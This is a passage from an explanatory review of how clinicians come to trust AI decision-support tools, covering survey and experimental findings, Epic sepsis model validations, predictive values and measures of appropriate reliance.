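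Clinicians' trust also depends on what colleagues and their institution say about the tool. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies. In one, from Swedish primary care, a recommendation from dermatologists was among the factors behind trust in a melanoma tool. Relying on that recommendation is reasonable, because a general practitioner who could check the tool's results unaided would hardly need it. In another, American ear, nose and throat specialists wanted an AI to agree with expert analysis and with their own clinical judgement. Wanting it to agree with their own judgement is riskier, because the tool may be right when it disagrees with them and would add nothing if it always agreed.

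Darla and colleagues also interviewed eleven clinicians, six of them nurses. The clinicians spoke well of "super users", co-workers who learn a new system early and then help everyone else. They were less happy with earlier systems that had arrived with little explanation and no chance to ask questions. Darla and colleagues conclude that bad rollouts leave lasting scepticism. Eleven interviews can't establish how long it lasts, but they suggest that a bad experience with one system can make clinicians distrust the next. Clinicians also form opinions of colleagues who use AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 276 clinicians.

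Many clinicians start using a large language model (LLM) before their hospital has told them anything about it. In *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists* (2026), a survey of hospital physicians at eight institutions, 67.1% of respondents had used an LLM in clinical practice. Most of those users had tried OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions, and more than half had tried ChatGPT. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (2026) focuses on adoption without an organisation's endorsement. A physician who starts this way can judge the tool only from a general attitude toward AI, some hearsay and a few trial questions.

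Validation evidence ought to outweigh all of this, because a validation study may cover hundreds of cases and a new user has seen none. Clinicians do mention validation when they discuss trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies and grouped the influences on trust into eight themes. One is credibility and validation, and the others are transparency, training and familiarity, usability, clinical reliability, ethics, human-centred design, and customisation and control.

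A project team can use this list to check that it has forgotten nothing, but the list doesn't rank the themes. Sixteen of the 27 studies were qualitative, and the search treated "trust", "acceptance" and "perception" as alternatives, so the review mixes attitudes with willingness to use a tool. The 40 studies that Mertz and colleagues reviewed were also mixed. Only 15 defined trust, no two used the same definition, and many of the 40 asked patients or the public instead of clinicians. People often mention transparency and validation when researchers ask, but that doesn't show how much either would change a decision.

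A published accuracy figure also leaves open one of clinicians' most sensible doubts, which is whether the tool will work as well on their own records. An emergency physician at Emory complained of "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs" in the records. If the developers tested the model on cleaner data, their result is weak evidence of how it will perform at Emory. Local validation addresses this doubt directly by testing the tool on the patients, equipment and records of the place where staff will use it.

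### Meeting the tool with a patient in the bed

Once clinicians start using a tool, they have to decide whether to trust it for a particular patient, not just in general. Darla and colleagues asked their 57 respondents whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. For stable ward patients, 75% would. Trust was lower for the other three groups, at 47% for ward patients who were getting worse and 44% for both critically ill patients in intensive care and emergency patients without a diagnosis. These three figures did not differ significantly from one another. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for those in intensive care.

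Clinicians could give such answers for two different reasons. They might believe that AI makes more mistakes with unstable patients. Or they might believe that it is equally reliable everywhere but that its mistakes cost more when the patient is very ill. Suppose that following correct advice brings a benefit *B* compared with rejecting it, and that following wrong advice does harm *H*. If *p* is the probability that the advice is right, following it is worthwhile on average when

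*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm from wrong advice equals the benefit from right advice, the clinician should follow advice that is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is four times the benefit, the advice has to be right more than 80% of the time. A clinician who thinks the tool is right 65% of the time would then follow it in the first situation and reject it in the second, while trusting it equally in both. The survey answers are consistent with either reason.

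But severe illness can also raise *B*. A correct sepsis warning is worth more for a patient who could die within hours, so acuity alone is not a reason to demand more of the tool. Five of the interviewed clinicians (three physicians and two advanced practice providers) worked through an imaginary case of a 54-year-old man in septic shock. They were sceptical of AI advice on the first fluids and on antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, where they already have a protocol to follow. They were more open to advice on later fluids, on drugs to raise blood pressure and on steroids. The patient was critically ill throughout, so their views probably varied with how unsure they themselves were, though five people are too few to settle it.

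Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals could test a phased introduction, starting with lower-acuity patients, where trust is highest, and then extending the tool to sicker ones. This has some merit, because staff have more time to catch a mistake with a stable patient. But the survey ranks settings by trust, and a hospital also needs to know where the tool is reliable and where it would help patients. Staff who learn to trust it with stable patients may also trust it in intensive care, where its error rate could be quite different.

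### A simple model of learning from experience

After the first few patients, learned trust should increasingly come from the tool's own record. If a clinician kept perfect count, a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), could describe their belief about how often the tool is right. Here *a* works like a count of correct recommendations and *b* like a count of wrong ones. The distribution's average, *a* / (*a* + *b*), is the share of recommendations the clinician expects to be correct.

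Suppose a clinician starts at Beta(8, 2). They expect the tool to be right 80% of the time, about as firmly as if they had seen ten recommendations, eight of them right. Each correct recommendation then adds one to *a*, and each wrong one adds one to *b*. Five of the next ten recommendations are right and five are wrong.

| Stage | Belief | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 |
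| After five right and five wrong, all counted equally | Beta(13, 7) | 0.65 |
| After the same ten, with each error counted three times | Beta(13, 17) | 0.43 |

The third row represents a clinician who remembers errors more vividly or takes them more seriously. After the same experience, this clinician thinks the tool is wrong more often than it is right.

More experience does not correct this habit. If a tool is right 80% of the time, then for every 100 recommendations the clinician adds 80 to *a* and, because each of the 20 errors counts triple, 60 to *b*. The clinician's estimate of the tool's reliability settles near 80/140, or 57%, however many years they use it. Errors may well do more harm than correct advice does good, but the threshold *H* / (*B* + *H*) already accounts for that, so a clinician who also lowers the reliability estimate counts the harm twice.

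How firmly a clinician holds the starting belief matters as much as its average. A clinician whose expectation of 80% rests on 100 locally tested cases starts at Beta(80, 20). Seeing the same five right and five wrong answers moves this clinician only to Beta(85, 25), or 77%. Good validation evidence should protect a tool from a run of bad luck in this way, but if the 100 cases came from patients unlike the present ones, misplaced confidence can persist through a run of real failures.

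The model ignores the order of events, but a clinician who sees five errors in the first week may stop using the tool before it produces the five correct answers. The model also assumes that reliability stays the same, although a vendor can update the software overnight. It has one number for all patients, while calibrated trust needs different numbers for different cases. It counts each answer as right or wrong, but an LLM's answer may be half right. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tracked how trust developed over a series of cases, with 68 professionals and 21 cases.

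Clinicians often never learn whether the advice was right, and this is the most serious gap in their feedback. Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time, and its user hears about every success but only half of the errors, because the patients affected by the other errors go home or to another hospital. For every 100 recommendations, the user counts 70 successes and 15 failures, so they come to believe the tool is right about 82% of the time and grow more certain of this every month.

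Clinicians' treatment decisions also affect what they learn about a tool. In the earlier example of 1,000 preterm babies, a neonatologist who treats every baby with an alert, and regards the alert as correct whenever the baby stays well, could count 114 successes instead of 16. Withholding antibiotics from all these babies would reveal which alerts were false, but no one could justify doing that just to learn about the software.

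### Physicians who saw every outcome

Giving clinicians the missing outcomes would solve the problem if they learned well from them. Vinas and colleagues tested this in two experiments that gave physicians complete and immediate feedback. They recruited people working as doctors through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed answers from 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second. Participants' professional experience averaged 13 years in one experiment and 11 in the other.

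Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented rare disease. The instructions described the drug as still under development and unproven. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

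The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues took the difference, 50, as the correct rating for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
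| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label, and afterwards they thought it had worked better in those patients. In the first experiment, they withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients in the low-sensitivity group. At the programmed recovery rates, between six and seven more of those 13 would have recovered with treatment.

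The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the AI's mistake. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would have seen about 19 recoveries among the "high sensitivity" patients and about 14 among the others. The first group did better because the physician had treated more of its patients, but anyone who compared only the total recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare recoveries among treated patients only, which were about 19 out of 27 in the first group and 12 out of 17 in the second, nearly the same proportion.

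This explanation works less well for the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group. The average physician left about 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. The physicians therefore had evidence on the screen that the drug was useless for this group, but they still gave it an average rating of 47. Vinas and colleagues describe this as an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened without it. Such illusions are more common when most patients recover on their own, as many do from ordinary illnesses.

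Some of the gap between 47 and zero may come from the scale. Zero is its lowest point, so mistaken or careless answers raise the average. The difference of about 20 points between the two labels does not have this problem, so it is the more convincing result.

It is unclear how much of this result is specific to AI, because neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or a group that believed a human specialist had assigned them. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, using labels they did not present as an AI's work. The physicians may therefore have trusted the labels simply because they were given them, whatever the source.

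Vinas and colleagues also concede that the physicians could have been sensible to defer to the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them that the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In the updating model, they may have started with a very firm belief. This is a good defence of their first few decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes and concerned a drug that the instructions had called unproven.

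The experiment was also artificial. Practising physicians know the diseases they treat, see test results as well as outcomes, and can discuss puzzling patients with colleagues, all of which could help them notice a bad tool. But they rarely find out within seconds whether each decision was right, so in that respect learning was easier in the experiment than it is in a hospital.

### Why experience alone may not calibrate trust

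Even a clinician who knew every outcome and weighed each one correctly would need about 250 cases to estimate the reliability of a tool that is right 80% of the time to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. At one recommendation per shift, that would take more than a year, and the vendor may have changed the model by then. A hospital can get there much sooner by pooling results, since fifty physicians would need only five cases each.

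Averages also hide errors that always occur in the same kind of case. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify pictures of tissue samples with the help of a simulated AI. It classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly, but always misclassified the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. Someone who learned from experience that this AI was right five times out of six would judge its overall accuracy correctly, but would still follow it in the cases where it always failed. Participants adopted the AI's error and kept making it when they later classified samples without the AI.

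A doctor who judges an AI tool by how confident they feel, without knowing the outcome, can count its errors as successes. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI advice. When the advice was right, their correct diagnoses of everyday cases rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. Wrong advice lowered correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points but raised the doctors' confidence in their decisions by 5.7 points.

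Information given before use might help where experience does not. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) used a similar task with 175 university students and found that they adopted less of the AI's bias when warned. The students were about 18 and had no patients, so the result only suggests that clinicians might benefit too.

### What clinicians say and what they do

Much of the research on how trust forms consists of asking clinicians about it. Their answers are good evidence of what worries them and what they want, but weaker evidence of how they will respond to a recommendation. Some of the findings also conflict.

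All 57 respondents at Emory rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases their trust. But in an Australian study that Mertz and colleagues reviewed, explanations did not improve trust among biochemistry staff. The same proportion of Emory respondents, 79%, agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. The general practitioners' rising confidence suggests that clinicians who know about this risk may still not notice when they are relying on AI too much.

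In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), trainee general practitioners in Germany typically said that they formed their own view first and then used an LLM to check it or to find diagnoses they had missed. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded", one of them explained. Interviews can't show whether the trainees actually do this or are describing what they think a good doctor should do. To find out, a researcher would have to record each trainee's diagnosis before and after the LLM's answer, and include some answers that were wrong.

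Darla and colleagues showed their 11 interviewees pairs of mock alerts about the choice of intravenous fluid. Eight preferred the version that did not mention AI, and some said that they were tired of the term or that seeing it everywhere could make them suspicious. Ten preferred an alert that they could choose to open, and seven wanted a fuller explanation with a link to the evidence. Each pair differed in several features at once, so the preferences can't be attributed to any one feature. Several of the researchers were also involved in the trial that the alerts came from.

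A randomized study of internal medicine faculty found no such reluctance in practice. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, the physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. The two findings are compatible, because clinicians can dislike a label and still judge the advice by its content. But removing the word "AI" from a hospital's alerts probably wouldn't make staff more likely to follow them, and it would withhold information they need to judge the advice.

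The equal adoption rates are evidence against the idea that physicians as a group are biased for or against AI advice. They also support the suspicion that the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study would have followed the wrong labels just as readily if a respected colleague had supplied them. But equal rates do not show that the physicians' trust was well calibrated, since they could be accepting the same mistakes from both sources. The rates could also be equal because about as many physicians favour the AI as favour the specialist.

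## Measuring the AI's reliability and clinicians' reliance on it

To tell whether clinicians' trust is calibrated, a hospital must measure how often the AI is right for a given kind of patient and, separately, what clinicians do when it is right and when it is wrong. It can measure the AI's reliability before any clinician sees the tool. Clinicians' reliance is harder to measure because it requires clinicians, cases with known answers and preferably a record of what each clinician would have decided without the AI.

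### How often an alert is right

Two figures usually describe a tool that gives yes-or-no results. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. But a clinician looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right. This also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

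positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 patients.

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 14% |
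| Share of unflagged patients who are well | 95% | 99.5% |

The 2% column has the same numbers as the earlier example of preterm babies. A doctor who learned to trust this tool on a ward where one patient in five has the condition would trust its alerts far too much in a clinic where one in fifty does. The lack of an alert is more reassuring in the clinic, but mostly because 98% of patients there don't have the condition.

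This calculation is accurate only if a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when it moves from one place to another. That assumption proved badly wrong for one widely used sepsis alert.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose electronic record has about 41% of the US inpatient market, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

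Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an independent test on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis and missed 1,709. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, so about 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who did not get timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

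Physicians could hardly have discovered this from their own work because they see alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out.

Epic and the University of Michigan defined sepsis differently, which partly explains the gap between their figures. In the university's press release, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

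The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the sites belonged to one hospital network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the other two results came from Michigan, so the combined figure is only a rough guide to hospitals elsewhere. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

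In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

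| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same encounters, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. But at least 74% of the new version's alerts were false.

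Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, so prevalence alone would predict a higher share of correct alerts at Michigan. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan would have had a positive predictive value of about 39%, but it had 13% because the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of its patients without sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs better on infections that begin before patients arrive than on those that begin in hospital, and that it performs poorly on the complicated patients of large referral centres. A hospital therefore can't estimate its own positive predictive value by combining another hospital's specificity with its own prevalence. It also can't rely on another hospital's alert threshold, since Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

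Even the 60% figure is too high. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. The analysis left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of patients with sepsis there.

When Patel and colleagues' review appeared, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies in it concerned first-generation models and that Epic advises customers to validate locally. Both points are fair, but in August 2025 Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used the first version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second. Two doctors discussing "the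 Epic sepsis alert" may therefore be talking about different models.

### Validating a tool locally

A hospital can validate a tool silently, by having it score real patients without showing the results to anyone caring for them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe such a trial at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system based in Boston, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 of the system's own encounters from 2023, then ran it silently from March to August 2024 and evaluated it on 198,494 encounters. Hiding the scores matters because a visible alert can prompt clinicians to place orders that many definitions of sepsis depend on, and those orders can then count as evidence that the alert was right.

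Before it can count errors, a hospital has to define a correct answer. Dutta and colleagues used three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

All three rows used the same patients and scores. The definition with the highest AUROC did not give the most reliable alerts. At every threshold, a larger share of alerts was correct under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1, partly because Sepsis-3 classifies more than twice as many patients as having sepsis.

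The hospital must also decide whether to count patients or predictions. At Michigan, the model scored a typical patient 93 times. When an alert counted as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, 13% of the flagged patients were true cases. When a high score counted as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, the figure fell to about 2%, and staff would have had to respond to 69 high scores to find one such case. Counting by patient suits a nurse choosing which patients to watch, while counting by prediction suits a physician deciding whether to act now. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many validation studies count by patient.

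A model's measured reliability also depends on the threshold for flagging a patient. With a threshold of 9 and the Sepsis-3 definition, the model at Mass General Brigham caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the flagged encounters were true cases. Staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, although a clinician could reasonably assume that it did. Statisticians call a model "calibrated" if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, which is a separate matter from whether a clinician's trust is calibrated.

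Calibrated trust depends on the case, so the hospital should then repeat the calculation for different groups of patients. The AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because it included the 68% of patients who went home from the emergency department. Only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily tell them apart from the sick. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

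Differences by race were smaller. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients. Wong and colleagues also found no sign at their four sites that the model worked disproportionately badly for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group. One weakness of such audits is that some groups include very few patients with the condition. Only ten patients in the category "multiracial or other" had sepsis under the SEP-1 definition. If a model caught eight of ten, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

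The other weakness is that the definition of a correct answer may be biased. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for additional care. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Less is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm passed over too many of them. An audit that compared its predictions only with spending could have missed the problem. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, carries a similar risk because it counts only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the records will show the overlooked patients as free of it, and a model that also overlooks them will appear to be right.

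Local validation also needs enough patients with the condition. With 100 cases, a hospital can estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about eight percentage points. At 2% prevalence, it needs 5,000 patients to find those 100 cases. A small hospital may take a year or more to see that many, so it may do better to pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

The same principles apply to software that suggests diagnoses, except that the hospital has to decide what counts as a correct list. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) evaluates a Japanese program that interviews patients on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. The list contained the final diagnosis for 45% of 381 patients from one hospital who were admitted within 30 days of using the program.

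Most American hospitals report some checking of this kind. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or health trajectories in 2025. In a 2024 survey published by ONC, the US government's health information technology office, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Fewer said they evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias). One person answered for each hospital, and a "yes" could mean anything from a six-month silent trial to a review of a few dozen charts.

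### What questionnaires and override rates miss

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. Choudhury and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted a recommendation, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it, and then averaged the three ratings. The ratings agreed closely, so they probably measure something in common, but this doesn't establish that it is trust or that it predicts behaviour. The average also could not be used to test whether transparency increases trust, because it already includes the transparency rating.

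Benk and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a rating of 5 on a trust questionnaire has no clear meaning. The step from 4 to 5 may differ in size from the step from 5 to 6, and no accepted formula relates ratings to the tool's reliability, so there is no way to tell which rating would be right for an AI that is correct 80% of the time. A questionnaire can therefore show that trust fell after an error, but not whether it fell too far.

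Acceptance and override rates record what clinicians do, and hospitals can often get them from their software at little cost. But a high override rate may mean that clinicians are correctly rejecting bad advice. At Michigan, where 88% of alerts were false, a physician who overrode 88% of them could have been right every time. A high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because the clinician might have done the same thing without the advice. These rates also count every response as either an acceptance or an override. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians often accepted part of a treatment recommendation, rejected another part or put off acting.

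If the advice is a number, such as a dose or a risk, researchers can measure how far it moved the clinician:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a physician puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the physician has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The measure is useful for comparing two ways of presenting the same advice, but it doesn't reflect whether the advice was right. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and erratic when the two are close. An average of 0.5 could mean that every physician moved halfway to the advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it. The measure also doesn't show whether the final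 estimate crosses the level at which the physician would treat, which is what matters most to the patient.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

A better test records the clinician's answer before and after the advice, in cases where the researcher knows the truth. The cases in which exactly one of the two was right at first then give two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often the clinician switches to the right answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.
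- **Relative self-reliance** is how often the clinician keeps the right answer when the AI's was wrong.

Suppose a clinician judges 200 cases. Both the clinician and the AI are right in 70% of them, only the AI in 15%, only the clinician in 10%, and neither in 5%. The clinician switches to the AI's answer in 70% of the cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 60% of the cases where only the clinician is right.

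| Right at first | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 140 | 140 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 21 |
| Only the clinician | 20 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 173 (86.5%) |

The clinician alone would have been right in 160 cases (80%) and the AI alone in 170 (85%). Someone who chose the right answer whenever the clinician or the AI had it would have been right in 190 (95%). The advice therefore improved the clinician's score by 6.5 percentage points out of a possible 15.

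A clinician who knew only that the AI was more accurate overall should follow it in every disagreement, and would score 85%. To do better, the clinician has to recognise some of the AI's mistakes. The clinician here recognises some, following the AI in 70% of the cases where only the AI is right but in 40% of those where only the clinician is right.

An acceptance rate would not show this skill. Suppose a colleague gave the same first answers and followed the AI just as often in the 50 cases where either the colleague or the AI was right, but not both. If the colleague chose at random which of those times to follow it, about 83% of their final answers across all cases would be right.

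Researchers have to report both ratios, since a clinician who never changes their mind gets a perfect score for self-reliance. Each ratio is also based on few cases. In a 20-case test with the proportions above, only three cases would measure willingness to switch and two would measure willingness to hold firm. People also sometimes correct themselves when they look at a case again, so a careful study needs a comparison group that answers twice without advice. Committing to an answer first may also change how clinicians treat the advice.

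The ratios count all errors equally, although missing sepsis may be much worse than giving unneeded antibiotics. They also leave out cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong, even though the advice could still move the clinician from a harmless mistake to a dangerous one.

Sakamoto and colleagues tried to measure calibration more directly. They gave ten physicians 20 written cases, each with the AI's ten suggested diagnoses, and asked whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. It was on the list in half the cases. The physicians judged this correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they judged the list correctly, they gave the correct diagnosis in 54.5% of cases, compared with about 21% when they misjudged it.

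Better calibration did not necessarily more than double their accuracy, because the question partly tests diagnostic skill. A physician who has already worked out the diagnosis only needs to look for it on the list. The ten physicians who had to answer the question were no more accurate overall than ten who did not (41.5% and 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

### Less trust in wrong advice, but frequent acceptance

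Choudhury and colleagues measured trust and reliance in the same people. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, for which GPT-4 had written a diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were right, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong. For every case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated their trust. They then learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost ten points.

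| | Accepted | Rejected or no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 568 | 112 (16.5%) | 680 |
| Wrong recommendations | 374 (50%) | 374 | 748 |

The participants made the right choice in 942 of 1,428 cases, or 66%. Accepting every recommendation would have been right in 48% of cases and rejecting every one in 52%, so they could partly tell good recommendations from bad ones. They also trusted wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors, and they gave these ratings before they learned the answer.

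Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them. For a less experienced nurse who found the case easy, the statistical model estimates trust at about 4.8 for a right recommendation and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for a wrong one. If people accept about half of the recommendations they feel neutral about, that could explain the acceptance rate. This is only a possible explanation, since the researchers did not test whether each person's trust predicted their decision to accept. But it suggests that a difference in average trust, however statistically convincing, can be too small to stop people from following bad advice.

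Participants received one of two sets of cases, and trust changed differently in each. In both sets, the first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In the first set, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the first four recommendations, fell to 3.6 at the fifth and ended at 3.2. In the second, it started at 4.8, fell to 3.5 at the fifth and recovered to 4.3 by the end. Trust fell before participants knew that the fifth recommendation was wrong, so they must have reacted to something in the case or the advice. Over the whole series, trust declined significantly only in the first set.

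The two sets contained different patients and, later on, a different order of right and wrong advice. One also had a limit of 45 seconds per case. Because of these differences, the study can't show why the groups' trust diverged. It also can't show which group ended nearer to the appropriate level of trust, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to an AI that is right 48% of the time.

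Participants who trusted one recommendation more also tended to trust the next one more. They may have carried over an impression of the AI, or they may tend to give high ratings in general. Their stated wish to use AI in practice predicted their trust in the individual recommendations, but their general trust in AI, which they rated before the first case, did not clearly predict it.

The study's headline figures count 50 missing responses, all from the group with the time limit, as rejections. Excluding them barely changes the share of wrong recommendations that participants accepted (51.7%), but lowers the share of right recommendations they rejected to 13.1%. Almost a quarter of the apparent under-reliance therefore came from participants not recording a decision in time.

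The study also lacks the unaided first answers that the two ratios require. Some nurses who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone, and nurses don't normally diagnose patients. In a study by Küper and colleagues, which Choudhury and colleagues discuss, 223 dermatologists judged images in their own field. They relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but relied little on the AI overall.

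The AI in this experiment gave wrong advice far more often than a hospital should tolerate, so behaviour that looks too trusting here could be too sceptical with a more accurate tool. If participants accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, but from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would make the right choice in about 80% of cases, compared with 90% if they accepted everything. Their selectiveness helps only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time. These figures assume that people would not accept more advice from a better AI, though they probably would.

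### Comparing the two measurements in a hospital

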